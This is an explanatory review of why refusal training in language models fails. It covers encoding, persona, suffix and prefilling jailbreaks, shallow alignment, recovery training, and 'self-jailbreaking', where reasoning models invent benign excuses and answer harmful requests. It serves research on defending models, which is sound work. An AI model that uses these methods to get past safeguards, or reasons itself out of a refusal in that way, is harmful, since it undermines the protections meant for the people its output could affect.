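# Why trained refusals fail: unfamiliar prompts, competing objectives and output drift

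## How models learn to refuse, and where refusal can fail

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train the models behind chatbots to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. This refusal training works on most plainly worded requests, but users and researchers have found many ways to make trained models answer anyway, and there are several competing explanations for why these methods work.

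### From text prediction to refusal

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not yet been trained to refuse requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on SORRY-Bench, a standard set of harmful requests, and an automated grader marked 39.0% of the answers as unsafe. The other 61% were not necessarily refusals, since a base model can also go off topic.

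Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers pair each prompt with a fixed example response and train the model to reproduce that response token by token. To teach refusal, they pair harmful requests with refusals. Surprisingly few refusals are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the trained model responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Similarly, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT examples for the Olmo 3 reasoning model use prompts from safety collections, and a different model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the responses. After this stage, Latif and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 8.9%.

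In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. The language model is then trained to write responses that the second model predicts people would rank highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from a reference copy of itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training as supervised fine-tuning on ideal reasoning and answers, followed by RL that scores the model's sampled responses for safety and helpfulness together.

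RL does not always include refusal training, though. The RL stage of the Olmo 3 reasoning model used roughly 100,000 prompts from mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Between SFT and RL, the developers ran preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of responses, one better than the other. Latif and colleagues found that preference tuning raised the unsafe rate and that the finished model's rate was 7.6%. So most of the fall from 39.0% came during SFT, but this result covers only one model, tested with one response per prompt.

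The two methods also differ in where the training text comes from. On-policy training uses responses sampled from the current model, while off-policy training uses responses from another source, such as a human writer, another model or an older version of the same one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, organise their survey mainly around this difference because it determines which situations the model meets during training. SFT is normally off-policy and RL normally on-policy, but the terms are not interchangeable. *EOPSA* (2026) describes on-policy self-distillation, in which the model samples a response and a copy of the model, with extra information favouring refusal in its prompt, acts as teacher. Training moves the model's token probabilities towards the teacher's, so every token has a target and no reward is needed. A difference in results between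 SFT and RL could therefore come from the reward or from the source of the responses.

### What each token depends on

Write *x* for the prompt and *y* for a response of *T* tokens. The probability *p* that the model gives that response is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdot p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

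Here $y_1$ is the first token, $y_2$ the second and so on. The response prefix, $y_{<t}$, is everything the model has written before position *t*. Each factor depends on the prompt and the response prefix. SFT makes the example response more probable by minimizing the sum of $-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over its tokens, and the prefix in each term comes from the example. When the example is a refusal, every prefix is the opening of a refusal.

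Suppose that refusal training brings the probability of a refusing first token to 99% for some harmful request. One response in a hundred then starts some other way, and the model must continue from a prefix that its refusal examples never contained. On-policy training, in which the model practises on prefixes it generates itself, may not fix this, because a model that almost always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful prefix for the reward to act on (Qi, Panda and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024).

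The prompt *x* in the formula can also fall outside refusal training, which covers far fewer kinds of prompt than pretraining does. The model may then be able to interpret *x* well without having learned to refuse it. Refusal can fail even when both the prompt and the prefix are familiar, because the same weights carry the effects of pretraining, which favours plausible continuations; instruction training, which favours doing as the user asks; and refusal training. These effects combine into one set of probabilities for the next token. When a model complies with a request it should refuse, the cause may be the range of prompts in training, the range of prefixes, or the balance of goals.

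### Jailbreaks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden request by submitting a modified prompt. They assume the attacker can only type into a chat window. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, also include changes to the system's settings, such as how randomly it samples tokens. The wider definition is more convenient here because some important attacks don't change the prompt.

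Four types of attack recur in the literature. Encoding attacks rewrite the request in a cipher or unusual notation that the model can still read. Persona attacks have the model play a character who is not bound by its usual rules. Adversarial suffixes are strings, usually found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request to make a compliant opening more likely. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening of the model's response or reasoning, and the model continues from there.

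### Measuring success

Researchers usually measure refusal failures by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under attack. A safety score gives the share that get a safe answer. Both depend heavily on how the experimenters count harmful and safe answers.

Studies of attacks on refusal need a way to decide whether an answer is harmful. Early studies counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrases, so useless answers also counted as successes. Most studies now use another language model as the judge. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels. The best judge agreed with people on 92.3% of one set of 400 responses. On a harder set with no outright refusals, human labellers confirmed only 64.7% of the successes recorded by one widely used judge.

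Judge errors can also create differences between models where none exist. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two models whose true rate is 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two models, one comes out at 60% and the other at 46%.

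The number of tries matters even more. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts will usually fail in a single trial. But if experimenters sample 392 responses and count a success when any of them is harmful, as one study did, the attack's chance of success is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. With 50 samples per request at a very random setting, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as harmful. The best purpose-built jailbreak in an earlier comparison scored 88% on the same model, under a slightly different judge.

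A low attack success rate can also mislead. A small model that cannot decode an encoded request will not produce a harmful answer, and Latif and colleagues warn against counting that as refusal. Whether a training step appears to make a model safer can also depend on the test. Latif and colleagues found the Olmo 3 reasoning model less safe after preference tuning, while Ettinger and colleagues, using their own evaluation suite, found that its safety score rose from 65.8 to 67.7 at the same step.

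A static set of attacks is a list of prompts fixed in advance, while an adaptive attacker revises prompts after seeing how the model responds. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts an attack as adaptive only if it searches against the live target, so a prompt that another model has rewritten once, without seeing any reply, is still static. Static sets take little effort to run and are repeatable, but developers can train against anything on the list, so a good score may show only that the model handles those particular attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence had success rates above 90% against most of them.

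The gap persists in recent models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that campaigns of 50,000 static disguises against Anthropic's Claude models succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. An automated tree search that keeps refining its prompts succeeded 5.02% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.75% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Fable 5 looks more robust than Fable 5.1 partly because it declines more often. It answered 56.1% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%. Adjusted for this difference, the attack success rates were 9.7% and 12.1%.

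Developers now tend to test both ways. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes repeat tests of GPT-6 Astra on known jailbreaks and new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such figures measure only the model's trained refusals. A deployed product also has classifiers and account monitoring, which may stop an answer the model would otherwise have given.

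### Three explanations and their repairs

According to the output drift explanation, refusal fails because the response reaches a point from which the model was never trained to return to safety. The mismatched generalization explanation is that the model's abilities extend to an unfamiliar kind of request but its refusals do not. The competing objectives explanation is that the prompt makes safety conflict with another trained goal, such as following instructions or continuing text plausibly, and the model pursues that goal instead.

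In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalization and competing objectives as two reasons trained refusals fail. Researchers still sort attacks by these two causes, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does. The case for output drift draws heavily on Qi and colleagues' finding of shallow alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

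All three explanations can apply to a single answer. An encoded request may get past refusal training that never covered encodings, and once the model has started answering, it may not have been trained to stop and refuse. Attacks that ask the model to begin with an agreeable phrase are harder to assign to one explanation. Wei and colleagues attribute them to competing objectives, since the model first follows a harmless instruction about wording and then continues its own text in the most plausible way. But the attack also makes the answer begin with compliance, which is the condition for output drift.

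The three explanations lead to different predictions about which attacks work and which repairs help. If output drift is the main cause, prefilling the model's reply should work even on a plainly worded request of the kind the model normally refuses, and training on a wider range of prompts should help little. If the main cause is mismatched generalization, an attack should weaken once training covers its kind of prompt, and attackers should do best with kinds that training has missed. If the main cause is competing objectives, an attack's success should depend on how strongly the prompt favours a goal that conflicts with refusing. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve this last problem, because the conflict lies in what training optimizes.

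The right fix depends on the cause of the failure. If the training prompts have gaps, developers can add variety. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports a relative improvement of 85.1% on a standard attack benchmark after training on a broad collection of plain and adversarial prompts, part of which later went into Olmo 3. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) also stresses that the refusals a model learns depend on its training examples. If the gaps are in the prefixes, developers can use recovery training, which starts the model from an unsafe prefix and teaches it to return to a safe response. One simple form, which *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) considers alongside ordinary SFT and RL, puts a few agreeable words before each example refusal. If the goals conflict, developers need to change the objective. The OpenAI reward that Yuan and colleagues describe attempts this by scoring the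 safety of the answer instead of checking whether the model refused. A developer who blames the prompts will collect more of them, but if the fault lies in the prefixes, prefilling will still work about as well as it did before.

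## Output drift: failure that starts in the model's own response

The output drift explanation grew out of exposure bias, an older problem in text generation caused by a mismatch between training and use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from a prefix taken from the example response, even if it predicted earlier tokens wrongly. This procedure is called teacher forcing. In use, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, argue that exposure bias still affects current models. Because every prefix in training is correct, the model never practises recovering from an error and tends to continue reasoning from a flawed prefix. Ordinary refusal training likewise gives a model no practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer.

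### How errors compound

The mathematics of output drift comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of an expert driver. The recordings show the road from the middle of the lane, because the expert stays there. When the program makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge, it encounters views that the recordings don't contain, and further mistakes become more likely.

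Let the task last *T* steps, and let ε be the learner's error rate in situations the expert visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give this bound on the learner's total cost *J*, where each step costs between 0 and 1 and π\* is the expert:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses a simple case to explain why the loss grows with the square of the task length. The learner makes its first mistake at step *t* with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, $T-t+1$ in total. For small error rates, the expected loss is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}T^2\varepsilon$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 100-step task loses about 4.9 steps on average and a 200-step task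 about 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The learner attempts the task, the expert marks the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. After several rounds, the data include the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The bound then becomes, up to a constant,

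$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* stays small and the cost grows about linearly with length. When a single mistake ruins the task, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears.

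Text generation fits this scheme if the situation is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token. An expert who took over partway through a harmful answer could stop at the next token, so *u* should be small for refusal, although the harmful text already written would remain.

Later work showed that the quadratic growth is avoidable in some settings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners trained with the logarithmic loss that SFT uses. The extra error grows only linearly if the learner can represent the expert exactly, it uses the same weights at every step, and the expert's actions are deterministic. If those actions vary randomly, as a human writer's do, linear growth also requires a condition similar to a small *u*. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token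 Prediction Barrier*, proved that error can again compound with length if the learner cannot represent the expert exactly. No real language model matches its training text exactly, so some compounding is possible, but the theory doesn't give its size for any particular model.

All these bounds average over situations that the expert or the learner produces. A model could satisfy them while behaving very badly after some rare prefix, which matters if an attacker can choose the prefix.

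### Do language models recover by themselves?

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) doubted that exposure bias does much harm in practice. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue prefixes of real text and prefixes it had written itself. If errors accumulate, the continuations of the model's own text should be clearly worse, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, the gap was around 1% and did not widen. Human raters found a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the context, again with no strong upward trend.

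He and colleagues also deliberately damaged the prefixes. Replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones reduced the quality score by around 10%. When they shuffled the words of a prefix and let the model continue, the effect of the damage faded as the new text got longer, which they called self-recovery.

This is good evidence against the idea that small errors accumulate until they ruin a response. It is much weaker evidence about refusal, because the scores measured how closely the output resembled ordinary Wikipedia text. A model that recovers from a shuffled prefix returns to the kind of writing it learned in pretraining. Half-finished instructions for a crime are already fluent, and the most plausible continuation is the rest of the instructions. To refuse at that point, the model has to break off a coherent passage and start a different one, which rarely happens in ordinary text.

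In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this pull towards continuing. They computed the probability that two base Llama models gave to each successive token of one refusal and one harmful answer for each of 256 harmful instructions. For both kinds of response, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They count a probability of around 0.5 for an exact token as high, because open-ended text can usually continue in many equivalent ways. A base model thus tends to finish whichever response has been started, whether a refusal or a harmful answer.

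### Prefixes the model writes and prefixes an attacker supplies

Discussions of output drift often merge two situations. In one, the model writes the bad prefix itself, because of an unlucky random sample, an unusual prompt or a mistake in its reasoning. In the other, someone else writes it, either through an interface that lets users begin the model's reply or by running an open model on their own computer.

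If harmful answers always start with a compliant opening, their probability is a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harm continues} \mid \text{compliant opening})$$

Refusal training can make a harmful response very unlikely just by making the model unlikely to begin one, and this is enough as long as the model writes its own openings. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes a compliant opening for the model, so the only remaining protection is the chance that the model will refuse partway through. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats prefilling as a different threat model from attacks that change the prompt.

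Strictly speaking, exposure bias concerns only prefixes that the model writes itself. The prefix supplied in a prefilling experiment often comes from another model and may be text that the target model would almost never produce. These experiments therefore show whether a model can return to safe output from a given point, but not how often it would reach that point on its own.

### Shallow alignment

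Qi and colleagues based the idea of shallow alignment mainly on tests of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They gave it 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then supplied refusal openings to the base version of the same model, which had received no safety training. Without an opening, 68.6% of its answers were harmful. Starting the reply with "I cannot" reduced this to 16.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, the longer phrase reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had evidently learned in pretraining that a reply that begins as a refusal normally continues as one. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by changing only the first few tokens.

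Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written by another model and compared the chat and base models' next-token probabilities at each position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they call shallow alignment. Once several tokens of a harmful answer are in place, the chat model continues much as the base model would.

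Prefilling had the predicted effect. When the response began with five tokens of a harmful answer, attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time on plainly worded requests that the model otherwise almost always refused. Random sampling led to the same kind of failure without a supplied prefix. When Qi and colleagues varied the sampling settings, the model gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the same instructions, which is consistent with the high success rate Chouldechova and colleagues got by sampling repeatedly.

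Fine-tuning experiments tested more directly how much the opening of a response matters. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and its token probabilities changed most at the start of the response. Qi and colleagues then trained on similar data with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later tokens only weakly. The final rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This result is consistent with most of the model's safety depending on its first few tokens.

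### Why ordinary training leaves the gap

Qi and colleagues argue that neither of the main training methods teaches a model to stop and refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. Supervised fine-tuning uses responses written as good examples, and nobody naturally writes a refusal that begins with two sentences of harmful instructions. Reinforcement learning also provides few examples of this recovery, because a model that already refuses rarely samples a harmful opening.

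The product formula implies that once SFT has made compliant openings rare, RL gives the model very little reward for learning to stop after one. If SFT has reduced the chance of a compliant opening to one in a thousand, stopping every time would lower the rate of harmful answers by at most 0.1 percentage points.

DAgger avoids this problem because the learner's early attempts contain many mistakes, and the expert's corrections stay in the dataset. The training methods RECAP and Self-ReSET are meant to close this gap within RL.

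Preference tuning is a partial exception, because its data contain unsafe answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of it, raises the probability of the safe response relative to the unsafe one. But DPO can make the unsafe response very unlikely by suppressing its first token, without changing what the model would write after that token.

Lyu and colleagues give another reason why training mostly changes the early tokens. The SFT loss pushes on a token in proportion to how far its probability falls short of 1. The base model already predicts the later words of a refusal fairly well, so it has little to learn from them. Lyu and colleagues prove that this effect concentrates training on the early tokens of a refusal, assuming that later ones have a probability close to 1. At a probability of 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the effect is probably weaker in real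 models than in the theorem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a more general cause. Early tokens influence the prediction of everything after them, so they receive training signal from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term. The paper applies this argument to SFT, RLHF and DPO.

Lyu and colleagues' account also suggests that a model would learn more from examples in which a refusal follows several harmful sentences. Such a refusal is very hard for the base model to predict, so the refusal's first words should produce a strong training signal.

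### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues built examples of just this kind. Each combined a harmful instruction *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. They inserted the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer after the instruction and trained the model to produce the refusal from there, minimizing

$$-\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Only the refusal counted towards the loss, so the model was not learning to write the harmful part. In half the cases *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with harmless instructions to preserve its general ability. The attack success rate fell at every prefill length they tested:

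| Harmful tokens supplied | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The success rate of the attack based on sampling settings also fell, from 54.9% to 11.3%, and the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell by a smaller factor. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against a reference model dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement on sampling is important because the model writes its own bad openings in that attack, so the training did more than teach it to recognize prefilled text. However, all the prefills in the table are shorter than the 100 tokens that training covered, so the results don't show how well the model resists longer ones.

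In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to training data in which refusals almost always come at the start of the response, a pattern they call refusal position bias. They sent 800 queries to Llama 3 8B Instruct across six kinds of attack. It refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 441 and 2.

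Yuan, Jiao and colleagues add a second objective to recovery training. A recovery example contains one switch from harmful text to refusal. The new objective trains the model to give "sorry" a high probability as the next token at every position in the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer trains the switch at 200 positions. With this method, the average attack success rate against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was 8.8%, compared with 70.6% after ordinary safety fine-tuning. They also report that training on harmful prefixes with a single switch was not enough against some attacks, including one that disguises the request as code to complete.

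They point out another drawback: a model that decides at the first token whether to refuse has only the prompt to go on. If the request is well disguised, the first clear sign of harm may be the answer itself. A model that can refuse partway through its answer can use that evidence.

### Refusal deep into a response

Shallow alignment persisted in models released after 2023. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues gave models harmful prefixes of tens to thousands of tokens. With 25 tokens, refusal rates on one standard set of requests fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant but refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. Recovery training helped less as the prefix grew. After 500 harmful tokens, a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 9B refused between 47% and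 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original almost never refused. The paper counted a refusal only if a stock refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so these rates leave out responses that changed course without one.

The same work suggests that the models still detect the harm while producing a harmful answer. In chat models, a special marker opens the assistant's turn. When Zhang and colleagues inserted this marker in the middle of a harmful answer, many models stopped and refused. For Claude Sonnet 4, this restored refusal rates to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations at the inserted marker could tell harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, and the same kind of classifier did consistently worse at the last ordinary token of the answer. Training seems to have tied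 refusal to the start of a turn, so the model doesn't use this information in mid-answer.

Some training methods improve resistance to prefilling without using prefilled examples. The training in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reduced the average success rate of short prefills from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. But Llama 3 8B remained highly vulnerable, with success rates of 83.5% to 87.5%.

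Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the standard DPO loss and changed the order of the training examples. They began with open models whose safety training others had removed. An example counted as easy if the model's own answer was already closer to the safe response than to the unsafe one. Training moved from easy examples to hard ones in three stages, and each stage used the model from the previous stage as its reference. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, prefill attacks succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% under standard DPO. For the two other models, the success rate fell from 41.6% to 29.1% and from 34.2% to 15.3%.

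Kumar and colleagues also measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Averaged over positions 20 to 100, the drop was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the new ordering. So preference tuning on ordinary pairs can suppress unsafe tokens well past the opening, even though the pairs contain no examples of switching from harmful text to refusal. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this stronger suppression of later tokens explains the resistance to prefilling. It may not be the whole reason, because the same models also gave fewer harmful answers to plainly worded requests, 9.9% on average against 23.5%. Training that strengthened refusal in general could have produced both improvements.

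Making refusal reach deeper into a response may not be enough to prevent a harmful answer. Lyu and colleagues let a model refuse for a while, inserted a short harmful phrase at a random point and had the model continue. Even after a long refusal, the inserted phrase could turn the response into a harmful answer. They conclude that models must be trained to leave a harmful continuation wherever it occurs. Training on the most damaging of several random insertions made their models more robust to this attack.

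*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead changes where in the response the model commits to answering or refusing, by training it to write an assessment, then a decision and then the reply. The trained model's token probabilities differ from an untrained version's throughout the assessment and most of all around the decision, instead of in the first few tokens. When experimenters overwrite the decision, the reply still becomes safer or less safe, depending on which way they change it. An attacker who could write the decision would therefore still have some influence over the reply.

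### Self-jailbreaking

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they continue from that reasoning just as they continue from the start of an answer. Drift can therefore begin well before the answer does. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) tested open models that developers had trained further on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code, giving each model 313 harmful requests without any attack. The share of requests that got harmful answers rose from less than 5% before the reasoning training to between 60% and 95% after it. The scoring was strict, counting any answer above the lowest level of a five-point harm scale as harmful.

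In many of these cases the model reasoned its way out of refusing. Asked to plan the theft of customers' card details from a shop, one model assumed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the prompt suggested it. Others assumed that the request was for a story or for education. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In more than 85% of the cases the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, so the models could still recognize harmful requests.

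Self-jailbreaking appeared in models whose reasoning training used only SFT, only RL, or both. RL on a model's own reasoning did not prevent it. One of the models, s1.1, had learned from 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the usual excuses in that data, so the model had not simply copied them.

To test whether the excuses cause compliance or merely accompany it, Yong and Bach paused the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had it rewrite that sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, keeping everything before it the same. They compared the model's internal activations on two scales, one associated with compliance and the other with perceiving the request as harmful. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived harm score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences barely changed either score. When Yong and Bach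 pushed the activations back towards perceived harm just after an excuse, the model refused more often.

This is the purest case of output drift, since the prompt is ordinary and the model writes every word of the bad prefix. But the prefix only partly explains the failure. In s1.1, the activations already leaned strongly towards compliance at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. The training on mathematics and science had apparently weakened refusal, and the excuses then weakened it further. Many harmful answers also came without any excuse.

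Adding about 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to s1.1's training data was enough to raise its refusal rate above 95% with no loss of reasoning ability. Around 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained a self-jailbreaking sentence, so the model often produced an excuse and then refused anyway. It had learned to recover from a bad prefix without being trained on the artificial ones Qi and colleagues constructed.

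### Predictions and limits

Output drift predicts two results besides the success of prefilling. First, if a model's own reasoning can lead it into a harmful answer, skipping the reasoning should make the model safer. Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which it did, by a wide margin. Second, recovery training should help against any attack that works by getting the model to begin its response badly, including attacks that don't directly alter the response. Random sampling, for example, succeeded less often after Qi and colleagues' training.

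Output drift does not explain the first token of a response. The probability of that token, $p(y_1 \mid x)$, depends only on the prompt, because the response prefix is still empty. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with a stock refusal for 96.1% of plainly worded harmful requests. If the same request in a cipher gets a compliant opening, the difference must come from how the model processes the prompt. Recovery training may still stop the answer a few sentences later, after the model has begun to comply.

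## Unfamiliar prompts and mismatched generalization

The simplest reason a model starts to comply is that the prompt resembles nothing in its refusal training. This is an example of prompt-side distribution shift, a difference between the prompts in safety training and those the model receives in use. Some shift occurs with every deployed model because developers can collect refusals for only a small part of what users might type.

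Shift alone does not produce a jailbreak. Models refuse many rewordings that they never saw in training, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, note that refusals tend to carry over to other languages too. Mismatched generalization, in the sense used by Wei and colleagues, also requires the model to understand the unfamiliar prompt well enough to act on it. Ability and refusal can each carry over or not, which makes four combinations:

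| | Refusal carries over | Refusal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Ability carries over | The model understands the request and declines | The model understands the request and answers it: a jailbreak |
| Ability does not carry over | The model declines without having understood | The model gives a confused or irrelevant answer |

The chance of a harmful answer is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{understands})$$

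A low attack success rate can come from either factor.

A model can learn to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if it doesn't understand the request. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, point out that developers can train for this, and that the model then also rejects harmless prompts of the same form. Such a model would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests.

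### The encoding experiment

Wei and colleagues' main example, from 2023, was Base64, a standard scheme that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The string looks like gibberish, but software can decode it exactly, and the large models of the time had picked up the scheme in pretraining. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests and encoded the request, the answer or both. They labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The last label included responses from a model that had not understood the prompt. These are the shares of on-topic answers:

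| Encoded text | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Request only | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer only | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Request and answer | 34% | 38% | 3% |

GPT-4's 34% is eleven of 32 requests answered and its 9% is three, so the differences among the small figures mean little. The increase when both texts are encoded is much larger and appears in models from two companies.

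The models' weakness to encodings came with their ability to read them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable of the three, looks the safest because it mostly could not read the double-encoded prompts, and 91% of its responses to them were unclear. Only three responses were clear, and one of those was harmful, which is about the same proportion as for GPT-4. Three responses are too few to prove much, but GPT-4's results were similar with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. ROT13 succeeded on 16% of requests, half as often as Base64, but 62% of the responses were unclear. Of the twelve clear ones, five were harmful.

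Wei and colleagues think safety training probably included nothing as unnatural as a request encoded in Base64, so GPT-4 never learned to refuse one.

More recent results are harder to interpret. Maple and colleagues tested eight open models, most of them far more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Plainly worded harmful requests got unsafe answers 11.1% of the time. Role-play and ready-made templates raised this to 35.7%, but encodings and small alterations of the text raised it only to between 12.0% and 14.9%. The models may have decoded the requests and refused them, or failed to decode them, and Maple and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data.

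The automated evaluator may also have failed to decode some of the answers. It flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a human-labelled calibration set as unsafe. At that rate, every attack category would score at least 37.9% on the benchmark, but all the reported categories scored lower. The evaluator must therefore wrongly flag a far smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark as a whole, and its error rate on encoded answers is unknown.

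Translating prompts into languages with little training data shows the same problem more clearly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried this attack on three open models. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a language-model judge given stricter scoring instructions. A matcher that looks for English refusal phrases would count a refusal in another language as a success. The stricter figure suggests that most of these responses belong in one of the three harmless cells of the table.

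### Why encoding the answer matters

GPT-4 refused 88% of the encoded requests when it could answer in plain text, so its refusals mostly carried over to the unfamiliar prompt. They failed much more often when the answer had to be encoded too. If GPT-4's only problem had been that it did not recognize an encoded request as harmful, encoding the request alone should have caused most of the failures.

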